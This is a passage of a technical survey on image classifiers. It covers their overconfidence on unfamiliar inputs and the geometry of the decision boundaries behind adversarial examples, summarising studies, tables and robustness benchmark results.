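Far along a ray, m grows in proportion to t and v in proportion to t². The numerator and denominator of z then both grow in proportion to t, so z levels off and the probability stays below 1. In the example with a lead of 0.3t − 1, the probability tends to 0.72 if the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5t, and to 0.99 if it is only 0.1t. The guarantee rules out complete certainty but allows high confidence when the weights have little uncertainty. This approximation does not move the boundary between the two labels, because z is zero exactly where m is zero.

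The proof covers two labels, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more, using random noise multiplied by 2,000.

| Training data | Confidence on scaled noise, ordinary | Confidence on scaled noise, Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% |

The last-layer method failed on MNIST, but an approximation covering all layers lowered confidence there to 55.6%. The all-layer version took 151 seconds to label the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer method and 1.2 for the ordinary network.

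Kristiadi and colleagues used unscaled noise to help choose how uncertain the weights should be, so the success on scaled noise is less surprising than it looks. A more useful result is that the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 74.5% to 57.4% on photographs of classrooms and other LSUN scenes, though it also fell from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the remaining confidence to the network's finite number of ReLU features. They add a random function that represents infinitely many further features. It has almost no effect near the training data, but its variance grows like t³. Since m still grows like t, z shrinks like 1/√t, and all labels tend towards equal probability. They prove this for any number of labels. The function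 can be added to an already trained Bayesian network without changing its average logits.

### Estimating whether an image belongs

Another approach is to estimate the probability w that an image belongs to the classifier's task at all. With K labels, the final probability of each label is

w × (the network's probability) + (1 − w)/K.

If w is 0.01 and there are ten labels, confidence cannot exceed 10.9%, however certain the original network is.

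*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) computes w from two probability densities, one for the task's images and one for a broad collection of other small pictures. Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, and the curves for the other pictures are wider. Far from all the data, the narrow curves fade faster than the wide ones, so w tends to 0 and all labels get nearly equal probability. Simple curves matter here because more powerful generative models can assign high probability to images unlike their training data.

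The curves also give an upper limit on confidence throughout a region. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest surrounding ball in which their classifier's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times equal probability, or 11% for ten labels. They then searched each ball for images that made a classifier more confident than a typical test photograph does. The search always succeeded for ordinary networks and for networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give every label equal probability on a broad collection of unrelated images. It never succeeded for their own classifier, whose CIFAR-10 test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

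The comparison favours their method because they chose balls where it could not fail. ACET, trained here on pictures from the broad collection, had no such guarantee and still did well, failing in 0% of the balls on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on CIFAR-100.

Bell curves are too crude to give useful guarantees for images that resemble the task's own. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) replaces the bell curves with a second network that computes w. Passing the lowest and highest permitted values of each pixel through this network layer by layer gives an upper limit on w that holds for every permitted change to the image. Training lowers this limit around unrelated pictures. The second network's last layer has only negative weights and receives features that cannot be negative, so features that grow far from the data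 can only lower w.

An earlier method applied such limits to the classifier itself, which restricted it to shallow networks and about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues keep the two networks separate, so the classifier can have any design. Their guarantee covers false confidence in unrelated images but not ordinary adversarial examples, because they do not try to protect the task's own images from attack.

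### An extra class that wins far away

An extra class for unrelated images, like Fan and Yezzi's noise class, is not guaranteed to be the predicted class far from the data. In a ReLU network its logit grows linearly, like the others, and another label's logit may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues instead make the extra logit a weighted sum of the squares of the network's last hidden features, with only positive weights, while the ordinary logits remain weighted sums of the features themselves. If the features grow without limit, the extra logit eventually exceeds the ordinary ones because the squares grow faster.

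In the earlier example, let the first label's logit be 0.3t − 1, the other ordinary logit 0, and the extra class's logit 0.01t² − 5. At t = 10, the first label's logit is 2 and the extra class's is −4. The two are equal at t = 40, and by t = 100 the extra class's logit is 95, while the first label's is 29.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. They set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted 95% of genuine test images, then measured how many other inputs it wrongly accepted. The scaled noise in the table is random noise multiplied by 10,000. The last column averages over four other image collections and two kinds of noise within the pixel range. All results are for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

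| Method | Scaled noise accepted | Other unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Bell curves fitted to the network's features | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The ordinary extra class had a standard error of 20 points over five runs, the same as one complete failure and four perfect runs would give. Squaring the features removed this unreliability. On unfamiliar images inside the pixel range, the ordinary extra class did just as well as the squared version, so the gain there must come from training on unrelated images. High confidence far from the data and high confidence in unfamiliar images are largely separate problems. Outlier exposure greatly reduces confidence in unfamiliar images without changing it far from the data. The bell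 curves solve the problem far from the data, but much of the confidence in unfamiliar images remains.

### Drift towards caution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less confident as inputs become less like their training data. Their predictions move towards the constant prediction that would minimise training error if it were used for every input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, which is 10% for each class in CIFAR-10.

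The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects and pictures of furniture in other styles. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant. The pattern held for several kinds of convolutional network and for one transformer, a small language model that classified product reviews.

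Kang and colleagues attribute the drift toward a constant prediction to features that weaken inside the network. Training images produce features that line up with the main directions of each layer's weights, so the signal stays strong. Features from unfamiliar images line up less well and shrink from layer to layer, so the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of its input. When they removed the signal entirely at a late layer, the remaining constants gave almost exactly the best constant prediction. They also prove, for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, that features outside a narrow set of directions lead to small outputs.

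A network can assign a low probability to every label and still have no way to abstain. In another experiment, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. A network that predicted the score of each action abstained more often as images became stranger, because a random guess among ten labels scores −3.5 on average. A standard classifier in the same experiments never abstained, however evenly its probabilities were spread.

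This drift is compatible with the far-field theorem. Kang and colleagues made images stranger while keeping pixel values in an ordinary range, whereas the theorem is about multiplying an image by ever larger factors. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by t also multiplies every feature and logit by t. Weak alignment makes the slope small but not zero. If the lead in the earlier example were 0.003t − 1 instead of 0.3t − 1, its label would still reach a probability of 0.9997, but only at t = 3,000 instead of 30.

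Within the pixel range, much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing averages with worst cases. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had lower average confidence on all four kinds of unfamiliar image in the table above than on CIFAR-10 photographs, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But its average confidence on them was still between 74% and 83%, far above the 10% it would have if it rated all ten classes equally likely. Fooling images and attacked noise come from searches for images that get unusually high confidence, and a search can still find these when the average is lower.

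Kang and colleagues themselves report exceptions. Adversarial examples produced larger features in an MNIST network than the original digits did, and they moved its predictions away from the constant, perhaps because the attack aligns the features with the weights. In a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, predictions moved toward the constant when the photographs were blurred but not when they contained scattered extreme pixels. This noise made the network's features larger and its age predictions higher. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

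## Why boundaries run close to natural images

A decision region can be in one piece, have no holes and still have its boundary very close to every natural image in it. Suppose that all cat images lie at the point (−1, 0) of a plane and all dog images at (1, 0), where x₁ and x₂ measure positions along two directions in image space. A classifier labels a point "dog" if x₁ + 10x₂ is positive and "cat" otherwise. It makes no errors, and each region is a half-plane, which is convex and therefore in one piece with no holes. But the boundary passes within 0.1 of both points, although they are 2 apart. The boundary x₁ = 0 would also separate the classes, and it would be 1 away from each point.

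Evidence that a network's regions are connected therefore helps little in judging its robustness, which depends on how close the boundary comes to photographs and in how many directions.

### Distance and curvature near photographs

Fawzi and colleagues measured how much boundaries bend. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two fairly small networks, they found the boundary point nearest each image and computed the curvature there. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits a bend, so a flat surface has curvature 0. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

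The boundary curved in largely the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues extracted common directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near other images also curved far more in these directions than in random ones. The first few directions look like small patches of stripes. The networks were vulnerable to changes along the shared directions but insensitive to changes along the rest.

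Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured distances in many directions at once. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and followed these steps for each:

1. Find the smallest change, within the permitted pixel range, that makes the network mislabel the image.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the first.
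3. Continue until there are 50 changes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Choose 100 random mixtures of these directions and measure the distance to the boundary along each.

The table shows how many of 100 images had a ResNet-50 boundary within a given L2 distance along the first or tenth of these directions. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

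| L2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few directions. The changes became noticeable to people only after the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

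In the ordinary network, every image had a tenth perpendicular route across the boundary shorter than 0.5, so the boundary must curve or fold around the images in some directions. If the boundary with each wrong label were flat, an image could have at most nine such routes. There are only nine wrong labels, and a direction at right angles to the shortest route across a flat surface runs parallel to that surface and never crosses it. This curvature is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' result, because 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available.

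Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. It affected distance and curvature much more than the choice of architecture did. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its exact curvature is zero almost everywhere. To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function.

These measurements contradict the conjecture that adversarial examples near photographs lie in isolated pockets. Mixtures of the 50 directions usually met the boundary at similar distances. If each direction led to its own small pocket, most mixtures would miss the pockets. In these directions, the correct label seems to cover a small area around the photograph, with wrong labels beyond the boundary.

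This evidence has two limits. Paiton and colleagues counted only crossings inside the pixel range, which covered at least 40% of the mixtures for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Their method shows that the wrongly labelled area is broad, but not whether it connects to the rest of its region, so it complements the path searches.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that boundaries come close to images by tilting. A boundary has to separate the classes where the data lie, but it also extends beyond the data. If the images hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt in that direction until it almost touches them, with little effect on their labels. In the opening example, the images vary only in x₁, but the shortest route from (1, 0) to the boundary changes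 x₂ ten times as much as x₁.

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as the angle between the direction in which the score rises fastest and the line joining the average images of the two classes. This angle is 84° in the opening example. They calculate that if the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, tilting a boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classifier's labels for only 0.2% of images. If the class averages differ only in the first direction, this tilt also brings the boundary about six times closer to those averages.

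Tanay and Griffin attribute tilting to overfitting, or fitting accidental details of the training data. They trained support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. They varied the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The tilt was 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. Weakening the regularisation also brought the training error close to zero but raised the test error. The changes that fooled the tilted classifiers were faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks.

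Tanay and Griffin also built a task without adversarial examples. Every image had a left half of random noise and a right half that was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so an attacker had to turn that half visibly grey to reach the boundary. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised classifier's boundary tilted by 3°, but an unregularised classifier fitted every noise image and its boundary tilted by 87°. This agrees with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that fitting wrong labels makes networks less robust.

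The extension to deep networks is only a hypothesis. If overfitting causes the tilt, better regularisation should remove it, but Tanay and Griffin write that they do not know how to regularise deep networks effectively. A penalty on weights works only if the classifier operates directly on pixels. When they rescaled the digits to equal variance in every direction, a classifier with a test error of 1.5% had adversarial examples at a distance of about 10⁻¹⁸.

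*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt in directions where the data vary little. This would explain the paper's observation that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the data manifold.

### Directions without data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise how many directions lead away from the data. If images lie on a k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional space, the number of independent directions leading away from the manifold, called the codimension, is d − k. To withstand changes of size up to ε, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has d dimensions even if the manifold has only two.

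Adversarial training checks labels only in balls around the training images, and these balls fill little of the tube. For a flat two-dimensional sheet with training points on a grid just fine enough for the balls to cover the sheet, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the balls fill at most π/d of the tube, where d is the number of coordinates. This limit is 31% for 10 coordinates and 0.1% for 3,072. A learning method that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls may therefore mislabel nearly all of the tube.

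A classifier can be robust even when the codimension is high. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so moving an input straight away from the manifold has little effect on the label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, a method that is reliable only inside balls around the training examples needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbours to achieve the same robustness. When k is 20, this is at least 1,024 times as many.

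In one experiment, ordinary networks learned to separate two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each. They became steadily less robust as the data gained more coordinates that were always zero, although the task did not change. A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled the adversarial examples made for these networks. Adversarial training on two parallel sheets also gave less protection as the codimension (the number of dimensions in the space beyond those of the data) rose.

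On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on changes of up to 0.5 per pixel that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those changes were designed to fool the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it too, though the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that adversarial changes point almost directly away from the data. The table gives the share of changes that are within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, alongside the share expected for random directions, which is calculated from the number of dimensions.

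| Codimension | Adversarial changes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the circle, so an adversarial change can be nearly perpendicular without favouring such directions. At codimension 500, the adversarial changes were perpendicular slightly less often than random ones. The angles are therefore weak evidence about photographs, which have a codimension in the thousands.

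### Clinging and dimpling

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a mechanism for deep networks. Imagine the images as coloured dots on a horizontal sheet inside a cube, with cats and dogs interleaved like the squares of a chessboard. One might expect the boundary to form vertical walls between the squares. Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces a nearly horizontal boundary instead, in two phases:

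1. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves quickly towards the sheet until it almost coincides with it.
2. In the dimpling phase, it slowly develops shallow dents that pass below the cats and above the dogs.

Shallow dents in the decision boundary are easier to make than walls between the classes. The dents can separate the classes if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, away from the surface of natural images, where there are no images to constrain it. But an attacker can then change the label of a cat image by moving it a tiny distance down, instead of a long way across to the nearest dog image. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise and not like parts of the target class. In this model, adversarial training only deepens the dents.

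Small networks trained on artificial data with two or three coordinates developed such boundaries. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the distance was already quite small before training.

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They compared unrestricted attacks with attacks that could move only along the estimated manifold or only away from it. Attacks away from the manifold needed changes just 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along it needed changes several times as large.

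Much of this difference comes from the number of dimensions. If the boundary were flat and the shortest path to it pointed in a random direction, restricting an attack to k of n dimensions would multiply the distance to the boundary by about √(n/k). The table compares this factor with the measured one.

| Images | Manifold dimensions, of total | Expected for a random direction | Measured for attacks along the manifold |
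|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the boundary was harder to reach along the manifold than chance would predict. It was also the only one on which ordinary adversarial changes were more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions. The evidence from real images therefore supports the claim that attacks mostly leave the manifold, but gives little support to the claim that the boundary specifically lines up with it.

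The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only roughly. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions, but only about 0.3 between images and their adversarial examples. Their mean squared error implies a smaller reconstruction distance, about 0.55, which is still larger than the adversarial change.

### Concentration of measure

Other arguments are meant to show that any classifier must have boundaries close to most of its inputs. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of spheres, cubes and many other shapes in high dimensions. If a set takes up a substantial fraction of such a shape, nearly every point of the shape is close to the set. The set can be a classifier's errors or the inputs with any one label.

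In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move only along the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

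They prove that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The best a classifier can do is to gather all its errors into a single cap around one pole. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's area lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends nearly that far and comes close to most points.

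With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Doubling the limit requires cutting the error rate to about 2 in a million. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

The limit does not apply to a network that makes no errors. With unlimited training data, a network with squared activations, which suit this task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes, and attacks succeeded even though random testing still found no errors.

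Other theorems cover all classifiers, including perfect ones, but need assumptions about the data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) proves that if a class of images in the unit cube is not too concentrated in any part of the cube, most of its images are either misclassified or close to an image with another label. For L-infinity changes, this guarantee becomes vacuous as the number of pixels grows.

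Photographs probably fail this condition. If a class fits into a part of the cube half as wide in each of 3,072 coordinates, its peak density must be at least 2^3,072 times that of evenly spread images, a number with 925 digits. The theorem also applies to any way of dividing the cube into labels, including human labelling. If it guaranteed invisible adversarial examples for photographs, they would fool people too, but Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments suggest that human labels are mostly stable under changes of that size.

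*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the condition on density with the assumption that a smooth image generator produces the data. A small move in the generator's latent space changes the image slightly, so concentration in the latent space carries over to images. The resulting limits on any classifier's robustness depend on the generator's smoothness and the dimension of its latent space. As with other results about generators, it is uncertain how well such a model describes real photographs.

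*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes theorems like Shafahi and colleagues' from those that start with existing errors. If the data are concentrated and the classifier makes some errors, the average squared change per coordinate that an attacker needs can shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies related mathematics to convolutional networks with random weights. If such networks have adversarial examples, the vulnerability can arise without training, though training could still reduce or increase it.

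### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* that the directions of attack contain patterns that help predict the label, whereas the geometric accounts treat these directions as uninformative. The paper calls such patterns non-robust features because a small change to the image can reverse them. In this account, a boundary comes close to photographs because the network relies on faint but useful patterns that people ignore.

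Shamir and colleagues describe their main experiment in a simplified form with two classes:

1. Train a network to tell cats from guacamole.
2. Use it to alter every training image slightly, so that it labels the cats "guacamole" and the guacamole "cat".
3. Train a new network on the altered images only, using these visually wrong labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

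The new network labelled a significant share of the photographs correctly, although its training set contained no picture that both looked like a cat and was labelled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the small changes contained features that also occur in real images of the target class.

In Shamir and colleagues' geometric explanation, the first network's boundary passes just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. The attack pushes the cats down through the boundary and the guacamole up through it. When the second network separates the displaced images by their new labels, its boundary ends up in nearly the same place as the first, so it also works on the original photographs.

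The opening example shows a gap in this explanation. An attack moves the dog at (1, 0) to its mirror image across the boundary, at about (0.98, −0.20), where it is labeled "cat". The cat moves to (−0.98, 0.20) and is labeled "dog". A second classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from these two new points relies mainly on x₁ and gets both original points wrong. A second classifier gets them right only if its boundary tilts in nearly the same way as the first classifier's.

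The geometric explanation must therefore account for why separately trained networks use the same directions. Shamir and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why adversarial examples often work on different networks, but they suggest that the shared shape of the data manifold may be responsible. Non-robust features offer a simpler explanation, because networks that learn from similar photographs can find the same useful patterns. Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary and associate non-robust features with directions that leave the manifold. But a direction along which real images do not vary cannot help predict their labels, so the features must involve at least small variations among real images.

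### Errors among natural images

Rejecting every input that lies off the data manifold would not protect a classifier from all adversarial examples, at least for artificial data, because Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the manifold itself, which was a sphere. According to Shamir and colleagues, *Disentangling adversarial robustness and generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) found that ordinary adversarial examples for images leave the manifold, and argued that those that stay on it are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a network makes on new test images.

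More training data should therefore reduce errors on the manifold, but ordinary adversarial examples could remain. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with circles fits this prediction, because attacks away from the circles succeeded even though the training points covered the circles densely.

Changes along the manifold also look different. In Shamir and colleagues' examples, such changes opened the loops of an 8 to make it more like a 2, or turned the grass around an aeroplane blue to make it more like a ship at sea. Attacks along the manifold therefore need a check that people still see the original class.

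### Predictions that separate the accounts

Measurements by Paiton and colleagues show that the error rate of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network cannot account for how close its boundary came to photographs. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, a network close to the theoretical limit can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away even though accuracy on unmodified images fell from 95.25% to 90.83%. The ordinary network was therefore far from any such limit.

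Higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which the data don't vary, but whether the boundary tilts toward those directions depends on how the classifier learns. Adding pixels did not make a linear classifier more fragile when Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200, which multiplied the number of coordinates by 51. The change needed to fool the classifier grew in proportion to the size of the images and was no less visible, and the classifier's error rate stayed at 2.7%. Networks trained on Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles, however, did become more fragile with extra coordinates.

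The tilting and non-robust feature explanations differ on whether an attack direction helps a network classify unmodified photographs. If tilting comes from overfitting, as Tanay and Griffin propose, removing the direction should leave test accuracy unchanged or improve it, whereas removing a direction that contains useful features should lower accuracy. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that at least some directions contain useful features, because patterns that only fitted accidents of the training set would not help a new network label test photographs. Networks could still use some directions of each kind.

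Of these accounts, only the dimpled manifold model predicts that the boundary should first approach images of all classes and only later bend around individual groups of them. Measuring the distance to the boundary during training is a weak test, because the distance can fall for other reasons. A stronger test would be to track the angle between the boundary and the manifold from the start of training and compare it with the angle expected for random directions. Shamir and colleagues' measurements on trained networks exceed that baseline on only one of three datasets.

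## Whether correcting the regions makes classifiers robust

An explanation of adversarial examples is more convincing if changing the proposed cause also changes robustness. Researchers have altered the training images, size and design of classifiers in ways that might bring their decision regions closer to human classes, then attacked the altered classifiers. Several changes that seemed to improve robustness failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

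Moving boundaries away from photographs raises robust accuracy by definition, because robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose nearest boundary is more than 8/255 away. It is less clear whether changing the connectedness, size or curvature of the regions would move the boundaries away.

### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 of its networks. The best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 75.28% against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and the best ImageNet network had 62.12% against changes of up to 4/255. The leaderboard leaves out defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang,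 Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that attacks designed for such defences often break them.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. The best robust network for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

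Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The best network is therefore about 15 points behind. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the attacks targeted a network, not people.

The record CIFAR-10 network is an adversarially trained WideResNet with an extra operation from *MeanSparse* (2024). Before each activation function, this operation replaces any feature value close to the feature's average with that average, so small changes often fail to reach the next layer. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71%, about 1.6 points lower, with a WideResNet of the same depth and width. Blocking small changes also leaves some attacks without a gradient to follow, which can make a network look more robust than it is.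 One of AutoAttack's four attacks needs no gradients, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### Adversarial training with generated images

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training error is still decreasing, which Huang and colleagues describe as robust overfitting. The most effective remedy so far is to train on millions of additional images from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures.

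Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of these images by training the same vision transformer on CIFAR-10 several times, varying only the share of generated images in the training mix. They attacked each version with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the network's error and brings it back within the permitted limit. This attack is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. The last column below is the second result divided by the first.

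| Generated images in the mix | Correct on unmodified images | Correct under attack | Share of correct labels that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% | 73.7% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% | 76.4% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% | 77.9% |

The generated images clearly caused the improvement, but only about a quarter of it came from better resistance to changes. The rest came from higher ordinary accuracy, which would have raised robust accuracy to about 69.6% even if the share of surviving labels had stayed at 73.7%.

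The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it added many points between the existing images but no new photographs. This fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument that adversarial training checks labels only in balls around the training images, which leave most of the surrounding space uncovered. With a larger transformer and longer training, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy against AutoAttack, close to the leaderboard's record, and 95.76% on unmodified images.

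Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model's internal features. They train the classifier on attacked images and penalize differences between its features and those the diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of each original. They report higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In their analysis, training on generated images led classifiers to represent images with fewer internal dimensions, but matching the diffusion model's features did not necessarily have this effect. A classifier can therefore become more robust without compressing its internal features, although we can infer little from this about the dimension of its regions in image space.

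Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens decision boundaries and moves them farther from images. Because it does both, we can't conclude from its success that flatness itself makes a classifier robust.

### Wider networks

Theory gives two reasons to expect wider networks to be more robust. Nguyen and colleagues argue that extra width lets a network keep separate pieces of a class apart, and according to Bubeck and Sellke's law, fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters.

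Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the effect of width on adversarial training. The training they studied minimises

error on the original image + λ × (largest increase in error within the permitted change),

where λ sets how much weight to give to robustness. They call an image stable if the network gives it the same label, right or wrong, everywhere within the permitted change. A network is robust on an image if its label is both correct and stable.

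When 34-layer WideResNets of different widths were trained on CIFAR-10 with the same λ, the wider networks labelled more unmodified images correctly, but the share of stable images fell with every increase in width. A network five times the basic width was slightly more robust than one ten times the basic width.

Their theoretical explanation uses the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the network's error changes near an image. They show that, for very wide networks, the same λ leads to a larger local Lipschitz constant. They recommend a larger λ for wider networks and report that this improves robustness. This is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which a large network is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one.

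The experiment does not test Nguyen and colleagues' explanation. Even the narrowest WideResNet has a first layer wider than its input, so their theorem does not imply that any of these networks must have connected regions.

More recent results suggest that network size is not the main limit on robustness on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and beat an earlier record-holder with 267 million by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computation.

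### Changing how the regions connect

The most direct test of whether topology matters would be to change it during training. *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology* (2018) proposes a penalty that does this. Persistent homology can rank the pieces and holes of a boundary by how much the classifier's score would have to change to remove them. In the two-pixel square, for example, a small island of "equal" inside an "unequal" triangle is easy to remove if the score there only slightly favours "equal". Penalizing such features simplifies the boundary without smoothing it everywhere.

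Simpler topology probably would not make image classifiers much more robust. A topological penalty would not change the tilted boundary between the cat and dog points in the previous section, because that boundary is already as simple as possible, even though it passes very close to both points. Searches of real ImageNet classifiers also found paths between the tested images and filled the loops, so a penalty might have few large features to remove.

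If Fan and Yezzi are right, simplifying the regions could make a network less robust. They blame the bridges that a network builds between separate pieces of a class, and a penalty on the number of pieces would encourage such bridges. But the penalty might help when some images are mislabelled. If a network surrounds a mislabelled image with its own island, removing the island would correct the network's labels for nearby images.

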